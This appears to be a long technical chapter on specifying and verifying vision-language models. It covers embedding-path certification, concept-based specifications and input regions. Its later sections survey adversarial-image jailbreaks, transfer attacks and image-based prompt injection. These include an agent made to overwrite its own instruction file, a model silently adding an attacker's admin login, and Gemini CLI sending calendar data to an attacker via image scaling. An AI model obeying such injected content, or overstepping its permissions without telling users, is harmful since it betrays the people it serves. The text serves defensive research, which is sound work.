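Yang and colleagues vary a photograph's embedding rather than the photograph itself, so they don't need a generator. Their method applies to CLIP-style classifiers, which choose the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. It takes one photograph and two prompts that differ in a single attribute, for example "A photo of a gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza". (Gyoza are Japanese dumplings, usually crescent-shaped.) The prompts define a path that starts at the photograph's embedding and moves toward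 "triangular".

All embeddings here have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two of them equals their dot product. Let z be the photograph's embedding, u the embedding of the first prompt and u′ that of the second. Unless u and u′ point along the same line, they span a plane, and the method constructs two perpendicular axes in it:

e₁ = u

e₂ = (u′ − (u′ · u) u) / ‖u′ − (u′ · u) u‖

It then splits z into two parts. One is the projection of z onto the plane, with length r. The other, z⊥, is perpendicular to the plane and so has a dot product of zero with both prompts. The method treats z⊥ as everything in the picture that has nothing to do with the attribute, and keeps it fixed while the projection rotates by an angle φ:

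z(φ) = r (cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥

At the starting angle, the vector is the photograph's own embedding. As its projection turns toward u′, the cosine with "triangular gyoza" rises and the whole vector keeps length 1.

The range also needs an end point, but there is no natural scale for how triangular a dumpling can be. Yang and colleagues suggest stopping the rotation either when the projection points in the direction of u′ or at the angle of a reference photograph that shows the target attribute.

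Now take two classes whose captions have embeddings c and d. The lead of the first class over the second is the difference between their cosines, z(φ) · (c − d). Substituting the formula for z(φ) gives:

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A = r e₁ · (c − d), B = r e₂ · (c − d) and C = z⊥ · (c − d). All three are constants once the photograph and the texts are fixed. The predicted class can change only at an angle where some pair of classes has a lead of zero. To find those angles, combine the sine and the cosine into one wave:

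m(φ) = R cos(φ − ψ) + C, with R = √(A² + B²) and ψ the angle of the point (A, B)

This is zero when cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R, which has at most two solutions in a full turn, unless A, B and C are all zero.

For example, let A = 0.03, B = −0.05 and C = 0.01. Then R is about 0.0583, ψ is about −1.030 radians, and −C/R is about −0.1715, whose inverse cosine is 1.743. The solutions are −1.030 ± 1.743, or about 0.71 radians (41 degrees) and −2.77 radians. If the range to be certified runs from 0 to 0.9 radians, only 0.71 falls inside it. The first class leads by 0.04 at the start of the range and trails by about 0.01 at the end. If there are no other classes, the prediction is the first class up to 0.71 radians and the second class after that, so the original label holds for about 79% of the range.

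With more classes, the program solves the equation for every pair of classes, sorts the solutions and finds the predicted class between each two neighbouring solutions. For 101 kinds of food there are 5,050 pairs and at most 10,100 candidate angles, which take very little computation. The image encoder, by far the largest part of the classifier, runs only once, to produce z. Because the later steps don't involve the encoder, the answer can be exact where verifiers of whole networks can only compute bounds, but the certificate applies only to embeddings.

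### A gyoza that turns into a samosa

In the paper's main example, Yang and colleagues rescale the angle so that 0 is the original photograph of a gyoza and 1 is the target. Moving toward "triangular" leaves the prediction at "gyoza" up to 0.77, then changes it to "samosa". Moving toward "soft", with the prompt "A soft photo of gyoza", changes the prediction to "dumplings" at 0.63. For a photograph of a samosa, moving toward "round" changes the prediction to "gyoza".

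They present these changes as plausible, and they are, but a safety specification also requires someone to decide whether the change at 0.77 is an error. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, so the classifier is wrong if the end of the path represents one. But the photographs in the researchers' dataset with embeddings nearest the end of the path showed samosas. If the path leads to samosas, the classifier is right to change its answer. The calculation cannot show which is the case. Norm balls had the same problem with the erased traffic light, but it is worse here because nobody can look at an embedding to see what it shows.

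To test whether the paths follow real changes, Yang and colleagues assembled sequences of pictures that gradually show more of an attribute. They fitted an arc to the embeddings of each sequence, calculated the share of the arc on which the original label held, and compared it with the share on their method's path. If the label held for 70% of the arc and 77% of the path, the discrepancy would be 7 percentage points. The baseline was ExactLine applied to a crossfade between two photographs.

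These are some of the average discrepancies on real photographs, in percentage points. The prompts column uses u′ as the end point, and the last column uses a reference photograph.

| Dataset and attribute | ExactLine | Prompts | Reference photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Human actions, viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Flowers, shape | 23.5 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
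| Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Mixed objects, style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

The version with a reference photograph was never worse than ExactLine in the 24 combinations of dataset and attribute. The version that uses only prompts was usually better than ExactLine, but it was worse on aircraft backgrounds and on style. The pattern was similar on sequences that image generators had produced for pets, flowers and food. For changes in flower shape, the discrepancy was 8.7 with prompts and 19.3 with ExactLine, but for food colour the prompts did slightly worse (9.6 against 9.3).

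However, a crossfade is a weak baseline, and the real photographs were not an independent test. CLIP ranked groups of photographs by how close they were to each prompt, and the researchers chose pictures from the top groups by hand, so CLIP's embeddings helped select the pictures that tested a path made from CLIP's embeddings. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the discrepancy for the reference version was exactly zero, which can happen because the label never changes on the arc. Yang and colleagues concede that such cases provide little evidence about whether the method puts a change in the right place. Where the label did change, the errors could be large. For aircraft viewpoints, the discrepancy was 27 points, which means that the path and the pictures disagreed, on average, over more than a quarter of the range.

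### From the embedding back to the picture

The arithmetic proves which class scores highest at each point of the path. To conclude anything about photographs, we also need to know that a real change in the picture moves its embedding along the path or close to it. Some array of pixels may well have the embedding z(φ), but it need not show a triangular gyoza. Reshaping a real dumpling would probably change z⊥ as well, because it would alter the shadows and the folds in the dough.

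The method also relies on text to define a direction for images. Yang and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they took families of prompts that differed in one word and ranked the prompts in each family by similarity to the best-matching prompt and, separately, by similarity to the image. In every family the two rankings agreed almost perfectly for some images, but the agreement varied between images and attributes. Second, they took pairs of classes from four datasets, drew a direction from the average image of one class to that of the other, and found that new images lined up along it in the expected order. This result supports using cosines to measure how strongly an image shows something, but it doesn't show that a direction taken from two prompts would work equally well, because the direction in this test came from images.

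To allow for errors of this kind, Yang and colleagues add a tolerance, δ. They assume that whenever an image and a text match in meaning, the distance between their embeddings is at most δ, and they then ask whether the predicted class stays the same for every embedding within δ of the path. Moving an embedding by δ can change the lead of c over d by at most δ‖c − d‖, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. The prediction at an angle is therefore safe if, against every other class d:

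m(φ) > δ ‖c − d‖

In the worked example, suppose the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so that ‖c − d‖ is √(2 − 1.8), or about 0.447. With δ = 0.03, the lead must exceed 0.013. It does so only up to 0.48 radians, so the certified part shrinks from the whole range to 54% of it. Once δ reaches 0.09, nothing is certified, because even the largest lead, 0.04 at the start, is too small.

For embeddings of length 1, the distance between an image and its matching text follows from their cosine:

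distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

A δ of 0.09 corresponds to a cosine of 0.996, so every matching image and text would need almost identical vectors. In CLIP, a cosine of about 0.3 is common for a photograph and its correct caption, which puts their vectors 1.18 apart. No certificate of this kind can exist at that distance, for any photograph or any set of classes. The lead is the dot product of z(φ), which has length 1, with c − d, so it can never exceed ‖c − d‖, and the condition fails whenever δ is 1 or more. A distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, so a single matching pair with a cosine of 0.5 or less rules out every certificate.

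Yang and colleagues did not estimate δ for CLIP, which they considered beyond the scope of the work. Instead, they tried a range of values and sampled random embeddings within δ of the path. The method certified a smaller share of predictions as δ grew, and the samples nearly always agreed with the certified predictions. The bound is a theorem that guarantees this agreement, so the samples check the program and not the assumption. Predictions also stayed stable in much of the range that the method couldn't certify, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the bound is conservative. But a random step in a space of several hundred dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so it hardly affects the lead. A systematic difference between images and texts could affect it far more.

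However, much of the distance between CLIP's images and texts is an offset that all images share. CLIP still classifies well because an offset that raises or lowers every caption's score equally doesn't change which caption scores highest. A single δ treats the whole distance as though it could point in the most damaging direction. The relevant distance is between the path and the embedding of the picture after a real change, and this could be much smaller than 1.18.

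The gyoza example gives a rough idea of the size of δ. The photographs nearest to the end of the "triangular" path had cosines of 0.91 and 0.92 with it, or distances of 0.40 to 0.42. A photograph of the same gyoza, reshaped, might be closer, but nobody has measured that. If δ had to be 0.40, the lead in the worked example would have to exceed 0.18, more than four times its actual maximum. The path itself is shorter than these distances, since with a projection of length 0.3, a rotation of 0.9 radians moves the embedding by only 0.26. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting for the offset between images and texts as future work, and they advise against reading their results as guarantees for safety-critical deployment. For now, the method is better suited to finding attributes that might change a classifier's answer, which someone can then test with real pictures.

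The method also handles only one attribute at a time, and only models that decide by cosine similarity. For example, it could be applied to a CLIP classifier that compares "a road blocked by a barrier" with "an open road" while the prompts move from clear weather to rain. It would not work for a text generator such as LLaVA, because no formula with one sine and one cosine describes the generator's answers.

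### Properties stated through concepts

Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had already used CLIP's embedding space to state properties of images in words. Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. One is that the classifier predicts a given class for image x. The other is that x shows one concept more strongly than another, by the cosine measure that the first section described. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them. For a classifier that sorts images into cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, an engineer can write:

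predict(x, truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

hasCon(x, metallic) and hasCon(x, wheels) and not hasCon(x, ears) ⟹ predict(x, truck) or predict(x, car)

The first line is the truck rule from the first section. In the second line, the concepts define the input region and the classes form the output condition, so one could in principle write "every image that shows a barrier" the same way. The term hasCon(x, wheels) means that wheels scores higher than every other concept on a list. Taken literally, this would make the example contradictory, because metallic and wheels would each have to score higher than the other. In practice, Mangal and colleagues restrict the list to concepts that are irrelevant to the image, so the meaning of "has wheels" depends on the choice of irrelevant concepts.

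Con_spec avoids part of the problem with δ because it compares two texts against the same image, so an offset that affects both scores equally cancels out. The comparisons are also simple to check, because "wheels > ears" holds for all vectors on one side of a flat boundary through the origin of the embedding space. This region has as many dimensions as the space, whereas the path between two prompts is only a curve.

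That region is usually too large for the property to hold. For a CLIP classifier to satisfy the first line for every possible embedding, the direction from "ears" to "wheels" must be a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the four directions from the other class captions to the truck caption. That would be a coincidence in a space of several hundred dimensions. If the direction is not such a sum, some vector scores highest for "truck" but higher for "ears" than for "wheels", even though no photograph may ever produce that vector. Con_spec lets the engineer restrict the property to a chosen set of inputs, such as a region or a collection of test images. Results for test images apply only to those images, and to choose a region the engineer has to describe the embeddings that real photographs can have.

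Mangal and colleagues also apply the language to classifiers other than CLIP, including a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on ten classes. Running CLIP's image encoder inside the proof would be too expensive. They instead fit a matrix M and a vector b that convert the other network's embedding into an approximation of CLIP's:

CLIP embedding of x ≈ M × (embedding of x in the other network) + b

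The fit minimises the average squared error over a set of training images. It makes the check fast because the proof involves neither encoder. But a small average error does not limit the error for any one image. The converted embedding of a particular photograph may represent wheels more strongly than ears when CLIP's own embedding does not.

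## What adversarial images reveal about the choice of input region

Every region described so far starts from a photograph or scene that an engineer picked, but an attacker picks their own image. Researchers who study adversarial images, which are made to cause a failure, have therefore been testing the engineers' choices. Many of these images fall far outside a norm ball around any ordinary photograph.

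### Who controls the picture

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish two attackers. A malicious user sends a harmful request and wants the model to answer it. A malicious third party plants something in material that an honest user's model will read, such as an email. The malicious user has no need for stealth, while the third party may have to work within tighter limits. With images, this difference affects which region a specification should cover:

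1. A specification meant to stop an attacker should cover every picture that the attacker can supply and would be willing to use.
2. Someone who tampers with another person's picture, and needs the change to go unnoticed, will use only pictures that resemble the original.
3. Someone who attaches their own picture to a harmful request can use any array of pixels, because they have nobody to deceive except the model.
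4. The right response to that request is a refusal, whatever the picture shows.

The input region for the tamperer surrounds the original picture, and a small norm ball roughly approximates it. The region for the malicious user is every possible image. A region that large makes sense only because the right response is the same for every image. It would be useless for the driving assistant, since "yes" is wrong for a picture of an empty road.

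The argument is weakest where it assumes that a tamperer needs to hide the change. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that detects copies. The pirate starts from someone else's video, but the viewers are complicit and will tolerate heavy cropping or a wide border. As long as the altered video shows the fight, its pixels can differ from the original's by any amount. Gilmer and colleagues also mention spammers who draw an advertisement from scratch to get it past a filter. These spammers control every pixel but can only use images that still advertise something.

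The choice of input region also depends on who will look at the picture and what they need to see in it. Suppose a person posts a violent photograph on a site where a model screens uploads. The person can upload any picture, but the required output, "violent", is correct only for pictures that still show violence. The input region should therefore be the set of pictures that show violence, and nobody has a formula for that set.

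### Screens and street signs

Agents, models that take actions such as clicking or sending messages, often read images that several people control. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. Each of its 96 screenshots has at least one area that an ordinary user of the app could plausibly fill. The attacker decides what appears in that area, and the app draws everything else.

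A norm ball is a poor description of the possible inputs when an attacker controls only one area of an image. The right region is easy to write down, with each value outside the area fixed and each value inside it free to range from 0 to 1. If a comment box covers 100 by 30 pixels of a 224 by 224 screenshot, the attacker controls 9,000 color values, or 6% of the total, and can move the image by an L2 distance of up to 95. The region is somewhat too large, because an app displays comments in its own font and not as arbitrary pixels. A proof would still cover everything the attacker can do, but a counterexample might be an image that no comment could produce.

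If the user asks the agent to answer the latest comment, the agent's output should depend on that comment, so the output condition cannot require the same output throughout the region. It can instead forbid certain actions, such as any payment the user did not ask for.

An attacker who alters a street sign controls the surface of one object, while the camera's position and the weather determine which pixels that surface affects. Gilmer and colleagues point out that, even without an attacker, self-driving cars have to handle signs that have blown over and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. For the driving assistant, a suitable region would contain every view of a barrier close ahead, with anything painted on the barrier. The right answer is "yes" for every image in this region, however conspicuous the paint. The region has to exclude images in which the attacker has dragged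 the barrier away, because the right answer is then different. Nobody can define this region in terms of pixels alone, but a simulator or an image generator could produce it.

Neither case fits the division between tampering with an image and supplying a whole image, but the principle behind it still works. The input region should let everything the attacker can change vary freely and hold the rest fixed.

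### Small changes that alter a description

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered 1,000 photographs so that models would describe a different picture that the researchers had chosen. No colour value changed by more than 16/255. They made the changes using three public CLIP models, without querying the models under attack. Across ten commercial models, the attack succeeded for 77.1% of photographs on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT 5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1, and the lowest among the ten was 62.3%.

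A language model scored how closely the description of the altered photograph matched a description of the chosen picture, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but in a separate test that did not use it, six of the models answered questions about altered photographs, and their accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning did not reliably help models resist the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort.

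If we accept the judge's verdicts, each success is a counterexample to the local property that the model's description of every image within 16/255 of a photograph fits that photograph. On average, therefore, at most 22.9% of the photographs could be certified for these models at this radius. On the six models that Nie and colleagues tested at several radii, the attack's success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255, so at most 52.3% of the photographs could be certified at 8/255.

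The true shares are probably lower, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. An earlier method that used the same three CLIP models succeeded only 36.2% of the time on the ten commercial models, which would have put the upper limit at 63.8%.

Most of these failures don't affect whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. A model that mistakes a quiet street for a market may still refuse them all. But in content moderation, the model's description of a picture is the safety decision. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Averaged over the four categories, GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the changes and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A person who posts such pictures could also make much larger changes, so the norm ball is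 smaller than the region needed to cover this threat. The result still holds, because a property that fails in the small region also fails in any larger region that contains it.

### Pictures made to defeat a refusal

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, ran one of the first experiments on how much the size of the input region affects refusals. They attached pictures to 40 harmful instructions, drew ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, an early open model, and checked by hand whether the model had complied. Some pictures were altered versions of a panda photograph, while others could contain any pixels.

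| Picture | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panda | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda, changed by up to 16/255 | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Panda, changed by up to 32/255 | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Panda, changed by up to 64/255 | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Any pixels | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

Given the original panda photograph, the model complied with about half of the requests in two of the categories. The property "the model refuses, whatever the picture shows" was therefore false even without an adversarial image.

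In the last two columns, compliance falls when the budget rises from 32/255 to 64/255. The best possible attack can't get weaker with a larger budget, because the attacker can still use every picture that the smaller budget allows. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. It possibly occurs here because the search looked for pictures that made 66 derogatory sentences more likely, rather than for the worst picture for a question about crime. The percentages show what one search found in each region, and the worst picture in the region could produce higher compliance.

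Qi and colleagues argue that defences which assume small changes no longer apply to such attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to hide anything. This agrees with the argument from control. The table also shows that refuting a property and proving it require different regions. Pictures within 16/255 of the panda were enough to show the model could fail, but a proof of safety would have to cover the pictures in the last row as well.

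Small changes to an image can still get some weaker models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes tests on BLIP-2, an open model, in which slightly altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. Given an altered picture of a stoplight, for instance, the model explained how to run the light without getting a ticket.

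### Transfer between models

Someone who has a model's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the model's output. Users of commercial models can't do this, but they can make an adversarial image with an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial one.

In 2024, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues) gave good reason to doubt that images made to defeat one model's refusals would work on others. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open models. An image made with one model, or with eight at once, always defeated the refusals of those models, even for requests not used to make it. It had little or no effect on other models, including those that shared the same image encoder or language model. The exceptions were near copies of the attacked model.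 On three models that differed from it only in having extra training data, harmfulness scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly stated that they were not claiming transferable attacks do not exist.

By February 2026 such attacks did exist, at least between open models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made a single picture with one open model and tried it on five others. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, compliance rose from 6.0% to 52.2%. Some of that increase came from the text, which the researchers had also changed. For four of the five models they tested the new text without the picture, and compliance averaged about 25%, against 58% with it. (Attacks that change image and text together need a specification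 that covers both.)

On three commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, compliance rose only from 20.0% to 32.3%. All three are small and well behind the current best, and the researchers had left out the most harmful requests. Some transfer to commercial models is therefore possible, but the result is little evidence of how the strongest current models would respond.

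Transfer is even harder when the attacker needs an exact output. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two earlier methods that rely on transfer could make an agent reveal private information or issue a specific command to one of its tools. Both methods failed every time, on both open and commercial models.

| Study | What the attacker wanted | Models tested | Without attack | With attack |
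|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Description of a chosen picture | 10 commercial | not applicable | 77.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 5 open | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | Harmful answers, milder requests | 3 commercial | 20.0% | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, testing earlier methods | Private data or an exact command | Open and commercial | not applicable | 0% |

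The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but the order makes sense. An attacker who wants the model to describe a market can succeed with many different sentences, while one who wants an exact command needs one exact string. Chen and colleagues note that a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible answers of length L, whereas an image classifier has only as many outputs as classes. Nie and colleagues found that the encoders of two open models represent images much as CLIP does. Misleading the encoder may be enough to change a description, but a refusal also depends on how developers trained the language model, which differs between companies.

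None of this changes what a specification has to cover, because "for every image" includes pictures that nobody knows how to find. If a picture made elsewhere fails on a commercial model, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a working picture for every model whose parameters they used. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed an attacker with no inside knowledge of the model and 16 assumed full access. Studies that assume no inside knowledge give a better idea of what outsiders can do now, but full access is the better test of whether a property is true.

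### Writing in the picture

A model that can read text in a picture may also follow instructions written there. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the instructions come from material that the model was only supposed to process. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of 12 instructions written in large purple letters across the middle of photographs, with success rates from 73% to 100%. However, the test was easy for the attacker because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the model had no other task from a user.

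Chen and colleagues gave the model a genuine task, such as reading a field on a form, and added one line of text at the top of the image. They counted the attack as a success only if the model issued the attacker's exact command or revealed private information. For commands, it succeeded at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rates for private information were substantially higher. On three open models the rates exceeded 82%. Earlier methods of writing instructions in images had reached at most 18% on the commercial models. They also tried the attack on OpenClaw, a working agent they had connected to a public chat channel. A picture posted by a stranger made the agent overwrite one of its own instruction files.

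*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports far lower figures from a public competition. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 1.1% of chats that involved computer use, where agents usually work from screenshots, and in 0.6% of those that involved other tools. Part of the gap comes from how successes were counted in the two studies. The competition's rate is successes divided by all chats, whereas Chen and colleagues revised the writing until it worked or they ran out of queries, and then counted the outcome once. If each attempt had an independent 1.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about two times in three. But counting can't explain the whole gap, since the first attempts by Chen and colleagues at eliciting a command succeeded 31.7% of the time on average.

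Legible writing falls outside small norm balls. If a line of black letters covers 600 white pixels, the L∞ distance from the clean form is 1 and the L2 distance is about 42. A certificate for a small ball around the clean form would still hold, but it would not protect against this attack. The attack is a counterexample to a different specification, which allows any writing on the form and requires that the agent never issue a command the user did not authorise.

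An image with faint text added can lie inside a small ball around the original image. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which the security company DeepKeep placed images with near-invisible text in a code repository. When a developer asked the model to add an information page to a website, the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, and did not mention it. According to Antipov, all four models that DeepKeep tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, followed such instructions, although they would have refused them as plain text. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and neither article gives success rates.

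If letters differ from a white background by 2/255, the image is within an L∞ distance of 2/255 of a blank page. Few people would dispute that a model should treat the two alike, so a norm ball fits this threat well, even though the attacker supplied the whole image. DeepKeep also used distorted letters, which defeated the software that scans images for text. People could still see those letters, so a small ball around a blank page would not include those images.

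Malicious users can also write the harmful request in the picture, as in FigStep, an existing method that Cui and colleagues tested. On another collection of requests, SafeBench, five open models complied 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 40.6% with no attack. The chat model's specification covers a harmful text request with any image attached, so it misses pairs in which the text is harmless by itself and the harmful part is in the picture. Although the region allows every possible image, it is too narrow on the text side.

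### Content that appears only after resizing

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but contain legible instructions once a program shrinks them for the model. The company demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded such an image, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. It did not ask for confirmation, because the default configuration for an add-on approved every action automatically. The company also demonstrated the attack on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other systems. It did not report success rates for any of these demonstrations.

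The attack works because the user sees the full-size file, which Vertex AI Studio even displayed on screen, while the model receives a shrunken copy. The assumption that a tampered picture must resemble the original therefore holds only for the full-size file. The shrunken copy has writing across it, so a certificate for a small ball around the shrunken original doesn't cover the attack. If the region instead surrounds the original full-size file, the attacker's picture is a counterexample whenever the changes to the file stay within the budget.

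An input region that contains all possible images avoids this problem. Resizing turns any file the attacker uploads into an array of pixels that the network can receive, and the specification covers every such array.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact image the model will receive. A preview would make the attack's hidden text visible, so a user might notice it, but it would not help against near-white letters.

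### What an attack does to a proof

If an attack succeeds inside the region, the property is false, and a sound verifier cannot prove it. If a sound verifier has nevertheless certified that region, it must have analysed a different system from the one attacked, perhaps with different rounding or preprocessing. If there is no certificate, the engineer has to change the model or settle for a weaker property, such as one with a smaller radius.

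A certificate remains true even when an attack succeeds outside its region. Suppose a verifier has proved that the driving assistant answers "yes" for every image within 8/255 of one photograph. Someone then paints a slogan across the barrier, and the assistant answers "no". The region left out something an attacker could do. No verifier can detect that omission, because the choice of region is an assumption about attackers, not a fact about the network.

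Qi and colleagues were pessimistic about certificates for models of this kind because the methods need too much computation at this scale, mostly require a fixed set of classes, and assume small changes. The last objection is decisive when the attacker is a malicious user, but not for every attacker. A certificate at 16/255 for a moderation model would rule out every picture that Nie and colleagues used to get unsafe content past such a model. The person posting the content would have to make larger changes, some of which would spoil the picture for its intended audience.

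A guarantee can cover every possible image if the decision doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a separate program checks the text of each request and refuses harmful ones before the model receives the image. For any text the program refuses, the refusal holds whatever the image, and proving this requires no analysis of the model. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action by an agent without the user's explicit confirmation. If ordinary software enforces that rule, it also holds for every image. Both measures have gaps, since the program can misclassify a request, the harmful part can be in the image, and a user can confirm an action without reading it. However, an attacker can't get around either rule just by finding an image that nobody tested.

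## Defining a safe output

The chat model's specification can cover every possible image, but it still needs an output condition that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones, including refusals. Nobody has a formula for which answers are harmful.

Simple formal conditions on the model's output text don't work. One such condition requires the model to give the same text as it gave for the original photograph. If the model says "Sorry, I can't help with that" for one picture and "I can't help with that, sorry" for another, the verifier reports a violation even though both answers are refusals. This is why Seferis and colleagues object to treating each distinct answer as a class, which would create one class for every possible text. A list of forbidden words fails too, because a harmful answer can avoid the words and a refusal can contain them.

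### Turning answers into categories

The simplest solution is to make the model choose from a fixed set of labels, like the driving assistant's yes and no. This needs no judge, but the assistant can't add conditions, such as "yes, unless the gate opens".

A robot's commands can also serve as labels. Seferis and colleagues give the example of the Stretch 3, a service robot with commands such as "gripper-close", "arm-raise" and "base-turn-left-slow". If the model's output contains a typing error, a simple program can match it to the nearest command. Even with a fixed list of commands, someone still has to specify which are acceptable for which images, because closing the gripper is fine around a cup but dangerous around a hand.

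For free text, the judge is usually another language model that labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless". Together, the model and its judge form a two-class classifier, so the noise-based certificates described in a later section can be computed by counting its verdicts. These certificates apply only to the verdict, not to any particular answer.

Another option is to group answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group, and the program uses a language model to check whether each later answer means the same as one it has already stored. If it does, it joins that group. Otherwise, it starts a new one. The program returns the answer that represents the largest group. This works for any question, but it only tests whether the meaning stays the same, and a model can be consistently wrong. The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because "slow down and prepare to stop" might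 count as equivalent to both "stop" and "slow down", which are not equivalent to each other.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues calculate how a judge's errors affect the result. Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the judge reports as harmless. Suppose the judge errs at the same rate ε in both directions, so that it flags a fraction ε of the harmless answers and passes a fraction ε of the harmful ones. The answers it reports as harmless are then the harmless ones it gets right plus the harmful ones it gets wrong:

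q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the judge labels 80% of outputs harmless and errs 10% of the time, the true harmless share p is (0.8 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.1), or 87.5%. With a finite sample, putting a statistical lower bound on the reported share q into the same formula gives a lower bound on p.

Their second theorem shows that q is a lower bound on p whenever q exceeds one half and ε is below one half, even if the exact value of ε is unknown. When most answers are harmless, a judge with equal error rates wrongly flags more answers than it wrongly passes, so the model looks less safe than it is.

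The formula is valid only if the judge has the same error rate on harmless and harmful answers. Suppose 60% of answers are harmless, and the judge passes all of these but also half of the harmful ones. The measured harmless rate is then 60% + 20% = 80%, which is 20 percentage points too high. Applying the formula increases the error. The judge misclassifies 20% of all answers, and with ε = 0.2 the formula gives p = 0.6/0.6 = 1, which would mean that the model never gives harmful answers, when in fact 40% of its answers are harmful.

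With separate error rates, a for harmless answers that the judge flags and b for harmful answers that it passes, the same reasoning gives:

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, the correct 60%. The reported share q is a valid lower bound on the true share of harmless answers exactly when the judge flags at least as many answers as are harmful. This is guaranteed when most answers are harmless and the judge is as likely to flag a harmless answer as to miss a harmful one, but such equal error rates are a strong assumption for a model that looks very safe. If a judge reports 99% of answers as harmless, it can't be flagging much more than 1% of the harmless ones, so equal rates would mean it also misses no more than about 1% of the harmful ones.

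A certificate about the judge's verdict holds however bad the judge is, because the claim "for every image within this distance, the smoothed system's verdict is harmless" concerns the model and judge as one system. A certificate about real harm needs a limit on the judge's errors. If 40% of answers are harmless and the judge passes all of those and half of the rest, it labels 70% harmless, and the vote is "harmless" even though 60% of the answers are harmful.

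The relevant error rates are also the judge's rates on a single request. Answers to noisy copies of the same picture tend to be similar, so a judge that wrongly passes one of them may well pass nearly all. A judge that is 95% accurate across a benchmark could have an error rate close to 100% on one request, and ε would then no longer be below one half.

### How often judges are wrong

*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges on 4,000 answers that people had labelled. Each request, such as "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of bleach, was harmful only when combined with its picture. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Japanese and used newer models. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026)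 compared a majority vote of several judges with human labels on 2,869 answers to requests placed in short comics.

| Study | Judge | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4o | 9% | 18% |
| Röttger and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 | 32% | 3% |
| Röttger and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 80% | 1% |
| Noe and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 3% |
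| Noe and colleagues | GPT-4o with a model answer | 30% | 20% |
| Tan and colleagues | Majority vote, harmful requests | 18% | 10% |
| Tan and colleagues | Majority vote, harmless requests | 42% | 23% |

(For the first two studies, the last column is an estimate from the published precision and recall.)

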